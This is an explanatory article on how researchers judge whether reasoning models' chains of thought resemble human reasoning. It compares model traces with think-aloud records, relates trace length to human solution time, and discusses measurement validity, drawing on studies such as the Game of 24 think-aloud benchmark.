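# Measuring how human-like a model's reasoning process is

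## What it means for a reasoning process to be human-like

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. This intermediate text, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, often reads like a person talking through a problem, false starts included. Researchers in AI and cognitive science ask whether the process behind the answer resembles human reasoning, and they measure the resemblance in three main ways. First, they compare the trace with a think-aloud record, which is a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem under set instructions. Second, they correlate trace length, the number of tokens (word pieces) in the trace, with the time people need for the same problem. Third, they judge step plausibility, which is how much a single step looks like one a person would take at that point. People use "human-like" in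 several different senses, and how to interpret a good score on any of these measures depends on which sense is meant.

### One answer, many routes

People and machines can calculate 42 − 86 in different ways. Many adults would notice that 86 is larger, work out that 86 − 42 is 44, and put a minus sign in front. Others would subtract 42 to reach zero and see that they still have 44 to subtract. A reasoning model might write that 42 − 80 is −38 and that −38 − 6 is −44, then write "wait" and check that −44 + 86 is 42 before answering. (These routes are invented, but each is an ordinary way to do the subtraction.) A computer chip subtracts the two numbers in binary in a single operation. All of these routes lead to −44, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one was used. The model's written steps don't settle this either, because a model that can produce −44 without writing anything may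 not have used the steps it wrote.

Experiments show the same gap between results and process. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and AI agents. On 13 of the tasks, their results did not differ significantly, and the median difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. The researchers then trained a classifier on features of how each participant did the task. On those 13 tasks, it separated people from agents with a mean AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It did about as well on the other 17 tasks, where the results did differ, with a mean AUC of 0.87.

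### Where the traces come from

By 2022, researchers knew that asking an ordinary language model to write out its steps improves its answers. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train its o1 models to produce a long chain of thought before answering, and the strongest open models now do this by default, as *Exstill* (2026) recounts. The reward in such training is typically an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) contrasts this with training standard language models to give responses that people prefer. For forty-two minus eighty-six, every route above earns the same outcome reward, and so would a page of nonsense that ends in −44.

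Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token, so it shapes the wording of each reasoning step as well as the answer. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning traces. A distilled model can therefore copy the stronger model's manner of reasoning, including words such as "wait", and any likeness to people in its traces may come from that copying.

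Researchers often cannot see a model's original reasoning traces. According to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, most developers of closed models publish only summaries, to keep competitors from fine-tuning on the originals. Researchers can still measure the length of a trace from the number of tokens billed, but they cannot judge its steps or compare them with a person's.

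### Five properties that come apart

A model gives human-like answers if it answers as people do, including when people are wrong. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested this with syllogisms. From "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays", people readily conclude that some students write essays. Far fewer people accept the argument when professors replace essay writers, although both versions have the same invalid form. The language models of the time made the same mistake as the human participants, tending to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

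A model can also become less human-like as its answers become more correct. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) report an example in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases...*: earlier language models came to make the intuitive mistakes that people make, but ChatGPT no longer made them. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that removing errors from a model can make it a worse model of people. They also question whether the ChatGPT result is evidence about reasoning, since the correct answers may come from memory. The test questions were 150 close variants of three well-known puzzles, and ChatGPT can recite one of these, the bat-and-ball problem, along with what psychologists conclude from it.

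A model can give human-like answers without following a human-like process. Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) points out that Centaur often still fits those choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which a person could hardly do. Conversely, a machine that turned every such subtraction round, as the adult does, but never made a mistake would follow a human-like process, yet its answers over a few hundred problems would be too accurate to be human.

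A human-like reasoning process can also be wrong. For example, a child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column will answer 44 to 42 − 86. Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* of *Computation and Cognition*, describes BUGGY, a model that accounts for seemingly random, silly mistakes in children's subtraction with detailed rules.

Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow a trace. A legible trace isn't necessarily human-like. A reader could easily follow a trace that counts down from 42 one number at a time for eighty-six steps, but would never reason that way. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) examines this difference in how models solve brainteasers, where both trying every possibility and having an insight can lead to the solution. The paper suggests that brute force may carry over less well to complex new problems,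 which is one practical reason to care how a model reaches its answer.

The remaining property is faithfulness, how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A tidy account of turning the subtraction round could be correct, legible and very human-looking, yet unfaithful if the model already had −44 before writing anything. The eighty-six-step countdown could be entirely faithful, and a trace in clipped half-words that no reader can follow might contain exactly the intermediate results the model needed. Richardson and colleagues regard traces as at best a partial and unreliable record of the process.

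### What kind of match the measures can find

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. In Marr's example of a cash register, this is arithmetic, which is why the order of the shopping does not change the total. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and the step-by-step procedure. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which are neurons in a brain and artificial units running on chips in a language model. In the subtraction problem, the answer of −44 belongs to the computational level, while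 swapping the numbers or passing through zero belongs to the algorithmic level.

Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence applies here. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a 1960s program that conversed by fitting sentences into templates. Some users were hard to persuade that it was not human.

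Strong equivalence is a very demanding standard, and Richardson and colleagues think it neither attainable nor desirable for AI, because a language model is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain. They propose a middle grade, in which two systems match on seven features of activity, such as generating and revising attempts. This is a reasonable way to compare very different machines, but it misses some of what the three measures are meant to test, since two solvers could both try, fail and revise without sharing any steps. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) instead treats likeness as a continuum. No model can copy a natural system in every respect, so researchers have to choose the level of description at which to require a match, which for the three measures is the algorithm.

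Outputs alone cannot establish a match at that level. Dawson, following Pylyshyn, lists three further kinds of evidence: which problems are harder than others, what errors occur, and what intermediate states the solver passes through. Solution times are evidence of the first kind. Suppose someone solves subtractions with negative answers by swapping the numbers and working column by column. They should take longer on 46 − 82 than on 42 − 86, because 82 − 46 requires borrowing and 86 − 42 does not. The chip needs one operation for either problem. Pylyshyn calls two processes complexity-equivalent when the resources they use vary in the same way with the input, and he regards this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. A mismatch is therefore evidence against a shared algorithm, but many algorithms remain possible after a match.

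Length-time alignment, the correlation between a model's trace lengths and human solution times on the same problems, is evidence of this kind, though usually coarser. It bears on the algorithmic level only through total effort, and only if token count tracks the model's effort as time tracks a person's. According to the McGovern Institute, Andrea de Varda of MIT counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the effort the problem takes. Pylyshyn warns that a program could calculate a person's reaction time, print it beside the answer, and fit the data perfectly without modeling how the person reached the answer.

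Think-aloud records offer evidence about intermediate states, so comparing a model's reasoning with them can reveal more about the algorithm than comparing totals. Pylyshyn accepts these records with reservations, because people skip states and sometimes rationalise afterwards, and because the method suits only slow, deliberate tasks. The comparison also needs a faithful trace from the model. Step plausibility needs both a faithful trace and a judge who knows what people do. Without both, a plausible step is just another output that resembles a human one, which is weak equivalence at the level of a single step. None of the three measures compares implementations.

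*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* sets a stricter limit, arguing that neither processing times nor verbal reports can help choose between computational models of cognition unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. Pylyshyn had already answered a similar worry by pointing out that every science relies on observations alone, yet nobody concludes that the shape of the earth is unknowable. He also argued that a theory has to produce the answer itself, while a reaction time is evidence of how the answer was produced. His reply seems right, but it shows only that evidence about process is possible, not that it is strong. Researchers still have to show what each measure is evidence of.

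### What a score can and cannot mean

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated, for instance with other participants. Low reliability in the human data limits how well any model can predict them, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose forty people solve a set of subtraction problems, and a researcher averages their times for each problem. The researcher then splits the people at random into two groups of twenty, and the two groups' averages correlate at 0.47. The standard correction for using half the people, 2 × 0.47 / (1 + 0.47), gives a reliability of 0.64 for the full group. About 64% of the variance in the full group's averages then reflects real differences between problems, and the rest is noise. A perfect predictor of those differences would correlate with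 the averages at only √0.64, or 0.8. If the length of a model's reasoning trace correlates with the averages at 0.6, it explains 36% of the variance, which is a little over half of what a perfect predictor would explain.

Suppose that the number of digits in each problem also correlates at 0.6 with the human times, and that trace length adds nothing once digits are taken into account. The human data are as reliable as before and the score is unchanged, but it no longer supports the claim that model and person share a process, because longer problems would lengthen both the traces and the times however each was solved. This is a failure of construct validity, which adding participants cannot fix. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) makes the related point that a model's outputs are often quite unlike the behaviour psychologists record, so the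 assumption linking the two needs to be tested separately.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran fifty models on the CogGym collection of 258 commonsense reasoning experiments and compared the models' average responses with people's. On text experiments, the best model reached a squared correlation of 0.59, against a ceiling of 0.93 between halves of the human data. Noise in the human data therefore cannot account for most of the shortfall. The comparison covers responses but not the time people took, so even a model at the ceiling would have shown only weak equivalence.

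### Which humans

People often do the same task in different ways, though the discussion so far has assumed a single human way. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and have to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7. Most people pick D, but many more pick 3 than 7. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such abstract versions right. Among their own participants, those who took longer did better. A model that always picks D and 7 is therefore unlike the average person or the average mathematician, though it may resemble a careful minority of either group.

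When people reason in different ways, their average may not describe any of them. Suppose half the participants solve 42 − 86 by working out 86 − 42 and changing the sign, and the other half subtract 42 to reach zero and then subtract the remaining 44. There is no route between these two, so a model that resembled the average would not resemble any participant. Nighojkar and colleagues argue that a model of human reasoning should predict the full distribution of responses, including how often people give each wrong answer. They add that people can reach the same conclusion by different routes, or different conclusions by the same route. Running a single model many times is a poor substitute for sampling such a population. Wu and colleagues found that repeated responses from the same model hardly varied, so they asked the models to state a distribution instead, which tests what a model can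 report about people more than how it reasons.

Novices and experts also differ in how much of their reasoning they leave on record for comparison. An expert who sees at a glance that the answer is −44 has almost nothing to say aloud, while a beginner who works through the columns may talk for a minute. Think-aloud records therefore contain more of the beginner's process, and a long, halting trace will tend to look human when compared with them. The same trace looks unlike anything a person would do when compared with an expert who answers after two seconds of silence.

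## Recording how people reason by having them think aloud

The most direct way to find out how someone solves 42 − 86 is to have them think aloud while they do it. Psychologists distrusted this kind of evidence for much of the twentieth century because behaviourists had dismissed it as introspection. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued for bringing it back on stricter terms. They treated speech as a measurement, like a reaction time, and proposed a theory of how people produce it, so that researchers could interpret it without assuming that people describe their own minds accurately.

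### What people say, and when

In this theory, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. People who think aloud voice some of those items. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work the speaking adds. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just says it, as with the digits in a mental sum. At Level 2, the person has to find words for a thought that isn't verbal, such as an image of where a puzzle piece could go. This may slow them down, but the theory predicts that it won't change the course of their thoughts. At Level 3, the person has to process the thoughts further before speaking, for instance by reporting only thoughts of a certain kind or working out reasons. This makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which may change their thinking.

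Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Some participants had to give a reason for every move while they practised on small versions. They later solved a six-disk version in fewer moves and less time than those who had practised without giving reasons. Asking for reasons may help people learn, which makes it a poor way to record how they ordinarily think.

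Researchers therefore word their instructions to discourage explanation. The script in the University of Edinburgh's *think aloud design kit* tells people to say everything they think from the moment they see the task, without planning their words or explaining them, as if they were alone. When people fall silent, the experimenter only reminds them to keep talking. Choi and Arguello (2026) did this in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* with people who were reading about gut health online.

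Many people, especially students, expect to explain themselves to a listener when asked to think aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up tasks to break this habit, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone doing this properly might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These are steps towards 24 × 6 = 144 and 24 × 30 = 720, and the speaker doesn't try to help anyone follow them. Good think-aloud records are often hard to follow, and a fluent, well-organised one may mean the person was explaining instead of just thinking aloud.

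It also matters when people report their thoughts. A person who speaks during the task can report what is in short-term memory before it fades, which can happen within seconds. Someone who reports later has to retrieve the thoughts from long-term memory, and may recall thoughts from a similar problem instead or fill the gaps with ideas about how one ought to solve such problems. Leading questions make this worse. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. It is much better evidence if the person mentions trying to get X while working. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared the two kinds of report on decision making and found that reports made during the task contained more segments and revealed more about the steps between seeing the problem and deciding. Ericsson and Simon accept later reports if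 the task is short and the experimenter asks immediately afterwards.

### What never reaches speech

Some processes leave nothing in short-term memory except their result. People recognise a face or a word in about a tenth of a second or less, and cannot say which features they used. Most adults who add 3 and 4 retrieve 7 from memory, so they have no intermediate step to report. When they multiply 17 by 45, they may hold a carried 3, then 315, then 765 in short-term memory, and they could mention any of these. Ericsson and Simon expect speech to capture steps that last a second or two, but not shorter ones.

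People report fewer steps as they become practiced at a skill, because a skill that has become automatic no longer passes its intermediate results through short-term memory. An expert may therefore have nothing to say about 42 − 86, but experts do talk when a problem is hard for them. In studies that began with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in the 1940s, strong chess players thought aloud while choosing moves in unfamiliar positions. Experts in such studies voice plans, evaluations and comparisons between alternatives.

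People also tend to go quiet when the work is most demanding, which is often when a researcher most wants to hear them. The psychologist Karl Duncker concluded that a record is reliable for what it contains, but that people may also have taken steps they never mentioned.

### From a recording to a search graph

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who dominated the study of problem solving from the late 1950s, developed a way to turn the fragments people say while thinking aloud into a description of their reasoning. They held that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching a problem space. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) defines a problem space as the person's mental picture of the problem, the goal, and the actions they will consider. People try an action in their heads, judge the result, and go back if they don't like it.

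The method is called protocol analysis. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes its stages. The analyst first transcribes the recording and divides it into segments, each about a single topic. The analyst then codes each segment as something the person now knows or as an operation that produces new knowledge, and uses these codes to draw a graph with a node for each state of knowledge and an edge for each operation.

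In the Game of 24, for example, players have to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The table shows an invented transcript for the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 9, coded roughly by the scheme that Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) devised for this game in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*.

| What the person says (invented) | Code | Numbers available afterwards |
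|---|---|---|
| "Four sevens, twenty-eight" | 4 × 7 | 2, 9, 28 |
| "minus two, twenty-six" | 28 − 2 | 9, 26 |
| "no, I've still got the nine" | gives up this branch | 2, 4, 7, 9 |
| "okay, nine and seven, sixteen" | 9 + 7 | 2, 4, 16 |
| "I need eight" | subgoal: have 8 and 16 | 2, 4, 16 |
| "two fours, eight" | 2 × 4 | 8, 16 |
| "twenty-four" | 8 + 16 | 24 |

Each node in the graph is a set of available numbers, and two branches leave the starting set {2, 4, 7, 9}. In the first branch, 4 × 7 leads to {2, 9, 28}, and then 28 − 2 leads to {9, 26}, where the branch stops. In the second, 9 + 7 leads to {2, 4, 16}, then 2 × 4 leads to {8, 16}, and the final step reaches {24}. "I need eight" adds an edge backwards from {24} to {8, 16}, because the person has worked out from the goal what they still need. The graph therefore has six nodes and six edges. It shows that the person abandoned the first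 branch but can't record why. Similarly, Wurgaft and colleagues give the example of a remark that the solution must involve some multiplication, which doesn't fit any of their codes.

A second person should then code the same transcript, to check that the graph doesn't just reflect one analyst's reading. Researchers often measure agreement on segment labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two coders agree on 85% of segments and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.75. Choi and Arguello used kappa to check how they had sorted participants' comments, and counted values between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial agreement.

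Whole graphs need a different measure. Wurgaft and colleagues count the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into the other's, then divide by the larger of the two node counts plus the larger of the two edge counts. Suppose the second coder of the invented transcript treats "I need eight" as a passing comment and leaves out the backward edge. One change makes the graphs identical, so the distance is 1 / (6 + 6), or about 0.08, where 0 means perfect agreement.

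Besides drawing graphs, Newell and Simon inferred rules about when a person makes a particular kind of move. As Ohlsson describes it, they looked at every state in which the person had made that kind of move and asked what those states had in common. They then wrote the rules as a computer program, ran it, and compared its steps with the person's. In effect, they were trying to establish strong equivalence for one person at a time. In several puzzles, they and their students produced programs that fitted people's behaviour.

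The method had largely fallen out of use by the 1990s. Ohlsson blames the lack of any systematic way to combine results from different people, while Wurgaft and colleagues point to the labour of coding what people said, which kept most studies to a handful of participants. Both problems matter when comparing models with people, because a researcher can't judge from a detailed account of three people how far a model falls outside the normal range.

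### Coding five thousand recordings by machine

Waterman and Newell had already written a program to do part of the coding for puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Language models now make this practical for ordinary speech. Wurgaft and colleagues recruited 700 people online and asked 640 of them to think aloud while playing the Game of 24. The other 60 were a control group and were not asked to talk. The researchers took 200 problems from a website that records how often players solve each one, and divided them into 20 sets of ten with a similar spread of difficulty. Each person did two practice problems and then one set, with up to three minutes per problem. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether the person was speaking and prompted them if they had said too little.

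The researchers collected 6,400 recordings and discarded 1,240 because they contained nothing relevant to the task. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained. The benchmark therefore describes people who are willing and able to talk while they calculate, and they may reason somewhat differently from those who stayed silent.

A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model, given ten worked examples, then converted each transcript into a short program that builds a search graph. Software checked every graph for mistakes, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times.

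To see how well this worked, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen recordings by hand, and the team compared their graphs with those of seven language models. Each model's graphs differed from the humans' graphs significantly more than the two humans' graphs differed from each other (p < 0.002 for each). For the best three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the distances to the humans' graphs overlapped substantially with the distances between the two humans' graphs. The researchers call the agreement moderate. They used Claude's graphs for the rest of the study because it made the fewest errors. Coding everything by hand would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude took less than two hours and cost $74.

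The graphs show that people search in similar ways. Compared with a program that made the same number of random legal moves, people were much more likely to repeat each other's sequences of operations, especially sequences of two or three. People also rarely tried division. They solved only 20% of the problems that required it, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem had never tried dividing. A researcher could look for the same patterns in a model's traces.

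Other results are less secure. People set a subgoal in only 9% of recordings, but they solved 65% of problems when they set exactly one and 53% when they set none. This pattern was weaker or not significant when DeepSeek or Llama coded the recordings instead of Claude. Those two models made more errors, so Claude's result may well be right, but it needs checking by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues also built the graphs on the assumption that people solve these problems by searching. They fixed the problem space in advance and recovered each person's path through it but, unlike Newell and Simon, didn't infer the rules behind anyone's choices.

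### Whether people know why they did something

The best-known attack on verbal reports came from social psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

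They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when pressed. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, and all of them credited the twirling instead. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what is likely to cause what, and are right only when the theory happens to fit. They admit choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

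Ericsson and Simon reply that these experimenters mostly asked people what had caused their behavior, and asked afterwards. A shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings has no memory of doing so. In some studies, people had to say why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, which they could not work out from memories of their own thoughts. In Maier's experiment, the people who didn't mention the hint said the solution had come in a single step, whereas everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. A think-aloud record consists largely of such results.

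What people say as they work also tends to match what they do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card and broke it on only 11 of 34,408 trials. But Ericsson and Simon concede that nobody had yet directly tested what Nisbett and Wilson's participants were attending to.

Their reply is convincing for reports of intermediate results, but it does little to support reports of reasons. In the invented transcript, "nine and seven, sixteen" is good evidence that the person considered 16. If they had added that they picked those two numbers because they were the biggest, Nisbett and Wilson's doubts would fully apply. Researchers who compare model traces with such records can therefore rely more on comparisons of steps than on comparisons of explanations.

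### Whether talking changes the thinking

Even an accurate record would be misleading if talking changed how people reasoned. Psychologists call this effect reactivity. Ericsson and Simon had only a handful of experiments on it when they wrote in 1980. In one comparison, seven people who thought aloud while looking for proofs in logic explored much the same paths as 64 who worked in silence.

There is now much more evidence. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent controls, as the theory of levels predicts. All the procedures tended to slow people down. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but others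 have found the same. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, for example, reports that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a verbal test of whether people reflect before giving a tempting wrong answer.

An average near zero can hide effects on particular tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that thinking aloud can affect performance. In one such experiment, it changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between gambles. When Choi and Arguello asked their 44 participants how thinking aloud had affected them, eight said it divided their attention and five said it helped them focus. All 44 had thought aloud, so the study can't show whether doing so changed their performance.

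The Game of 24 study is a more direct test, using arithmetic. People who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, and the control group solved 53% of the same problems. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067), but with only 60 people in the control group, a small real effect remains possible. To check whether thinking aloud changed which problems were hard, the researchers correlated success rates problem by problem. The correlation between think-aloud and control participants was 0.79. This was not significantly lower than the 0.83 between random groups of think-aloud participants, which is roughly the highest correlation one could expect given the noise.

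Thinking aloud slowed people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1 (p = 0.008). But the same problems took longest whether people talked or worked in silence, and the two groups' average times per problem correlated at 0.95. Researchers can therefore use think-aloud recordings to see which of these problems take people longer, but they shouldn't mix the times with those of people who worked in silence.

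## Comparing model traces with think-aloud records

Researchers give people and models the same problems, record the people thinking aloud, and code the transcripts and the models' traces with a single scheme, which is a list of behaviours with rules for recognising each one. For 42 − 86, a coder might mark a person's "eighty-six is bigger" as picking out a relevant feature, and a model's "wait, −44 + 86 is 42" as verification. The researchers can then compare how often each behaviour occurs, in what order, and how well it predicts a correct answer. A model could verify as often as people do and still differ from them, for example by checking only after it has settled on an answer, or by checking in a way that never catches a mistake.

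### Twenty-eight elements and thirty shared problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares model traces with think-aloud records on a large scale, and its current version has far more human data than the original. It sorts 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science into four groups.

| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
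|---|---|---|
| Invariants: properties that valid reasoning keeps throughout | 4 | logical coherence (avoiding contradictions), compositionality (building complex ideas from simpler ones) |
| Metacognitive controls: choosing and monitoring how to reason | 5 | self-awareness (judging what one knows and can solve), goal management |
| Representations: ways of organising knowledge and steps | 7 | sequential, hierarchical and causal organisation |
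| Operations: actions that build, check or change a representation | 12 | verification, selective attention, forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal) |

The researchers coded 192,212 model traces. Of these, 169,552 came from 16 reasoning models working on 10,597 text problems, and 4,660 came from a model that reasons about audio. The other 18,000 came from a published set of image problems. Some of these 18,000 were taken from existing mathematics, physics, coding and chess datasets, and the rest began as templates that frontier models polished, so they don't show how any one model solves a problem. The paper counts this set as one model to reach its total of 18.

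The comparison with people uses much less material. The researchers wrote 30 problems that need no expertise: ten story problems that involve a calculation, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses with several parties and no clear goal. They recruited 240 people online and got 1,346 usable think-aloud records from 236 of them. They also took one trace per problem from each of 15 text models, for a total of 450.

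GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, coded each trace. It marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present or 2 if clearly present. Its instructions defined each element, listed signs to look for and included worked examples. To develop these instructions, the researchers collected pilot traces from 18 people, had two human coders score each one, and kept the lower of the two scores, so an element counted as present only if both coders saw it. The same coders then reviewed GPT-4.1's work over several rounds.

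This is a sensible way to write instructions, but it doesn't measure how reliable the final coding is. The paper gives no figure for agreement between GPT-4.1 and human coders on the 28 elements. Its only agreement figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.593, comes from a separate analysis of which elements researchers study in 1,598 papers. Some elements, such as "adaptive detail management", look much harder to recognise than verification, so small differences between people and models on them are weak evidence of a real difference.

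Longer traces contain more elements, and the median trace had 475 words for models and 326 for people. The researchers therefore multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median over all traces. A score of 2 becomes about 1.92 in a trace of 475 words and 2.04 in one of 326. They chose logarithms because a score can't go above 2, so extra words add less and less. Log length also explained 58% of the variance in the models' total scores, compared with 6% for raw length.

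After this correction, models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements. The gap was large for sequential organisation, where models scored 1.82 and people 1.09. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. People scored higher than models on context awareness (0.62 against 0.51), which means taking in one's circumstances and the other people involved, and slightly higher on self-awareness (0.86 against 0.80). Spatial organisation was almost absent from both.

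One of the diagnosis problems shows where these two exceptions may come from. In it, "you" feel disconnected from a close friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant stepped into the role and talked about why the delays hurt, while the model treated the problem as someone else's and set out in its trace to analyse "the situation the user described". This difference in approach need not mean that people monitor their own reasoning more.

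Press accounts describe an earlier version of the study, which had only 54 human records. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, for instance, reported that people used more abstraction and switched more flexibly between representations. In the current data, models score higher than people on abstraction (0.79 against 0.49) and on restructuring a problem (0.74 against 0.47). The 30 new problems also don't include the types used as examples in the article, a checkerboard puzzle and a plan for health care reform.

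### How failed attempts differ

GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, comparing each one with a reference answer five times and taking the majority verdict. It rated 507 of the human answers correct and 836 incorrect. For problems without a checkable answer, the reference was a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "correct" there means that GPT-4.1 rated the answer at least as good as Claude's.

Logical coherence dropped more in people than in models when they failed. People's average score was 1.81 in correct attempts and 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' score fell by only 0.18, from 1.94. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that what people say follows their thinking, so both become less coherent together, whereas language models may produce locally consistent text by default. If so, readers can't rely on a model's trace to sound wrong when the reasoning behind it has failed.

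This result is more convincing than the raw frequencies because it compares speech with speech and writing with writing, but it has weaknesses. The averages imply that only about 90 of the 450 model traces were incorrect. A three-point scale also can't distinguish degrees of coherence when nearly all the traces score close to 2. And coherence was lower on case analyses than on story problems in both groups, so part of the drop in human coherence could have arisen because people got more of the case analyses wrong.

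Failure did show in the models' verification scores, which were 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones. People's scores fell less, from 0.55 to 0.32. People instead gave more of their reasoning to metacognitive controls when they failed (25%) than when they succeeded (17%). Much of this was self-awareness, such as the remark "I am not good at this type of problems." In a model's trace, a missing check may therefore be a better sign of a wrong answer than a muddled argument.

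People and models also responded differently to less structured problems. From story problems to case analyses, the models' scores fell by 0.76 for verification and 0.72 for evaluation of overall progress, while people's fell by only 0.16 and 0.08. Goal management fell by 0.38 in models and rose by 0.08 in people. The researchers conclude that people monitor themselves more when a problem is uncertain, and models when an answer can be checked. But the evidence mostly shows that people kept monitoring at a similar level.

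Correct answers were associated with largely the same elements in people and models, above all forward chaining, compositionality, selective attention and breaking a problem into parts. Across the 28 elements, the differences between correct and incorrect attempts correlated at 0.62 between people and models. The correlation fell to 0.29 when it used each element's share of the trace instead of its score. The researchers offer a more modest explanation than a shared way of reasoning: the problems may require these elements of any reasoner. For example, a person or a program calculating a train's arrival time has to work forward from the numbers given.

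### Comparing the order of steps

To represent order, Li, Kargupta and colleagues turned each trace into a graph, with elements as nodes and edges based on where GPT-4.1 marked those elements in the text. Suppose it marks selective attention from character 0 to 100. If it also marks logical coherence from 5 to 110, the two elements are parallel, because their starts and ends differ by a total of 15 characters, within the limit of 20. If it marks compositionality from 60 to 110, selective attention contains compositionality, because 40 of those 50 characters lie inside the selective attention passage, which meets the 80% threshold. Forward chaining that starts at character 120 comes next.

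Under the rules as the paper states them, even a short passage inside a much longer one counts as coming next. Some of the order in these graphs may therefore come from how GPT-4.1 drew the boundaries.

The researchers then summarised many graphs in a single chain of up to seven elements, which they call a topology. The typical topology starts with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly follows the most common edge to a new element. The successful topology follows the elements and edges most strongly associated with correct answers. Because the procedure chooses each link separately, the whole chain may not appear in any single trace.

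Forward chaining was the most common opening in the large collection of model traces. It came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems, while the successful topologies for both began with selective attention. The researchers conclude that models most often start constructing a solution before they have represented the problem, though over half of the traces on each type of problem opened in some other way.

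People and models also differ less than this conclusion suggests. On the shared story problems, the successful topologies of both groups began with forward chaining, so calculating straight away can be the right approach. On the case analyses, the typical topologies of both groups began with logical coherence, and selective attention came second for people and third for models. The clearest evidence that models start too soon comes from comparing them with their own successful attempts.

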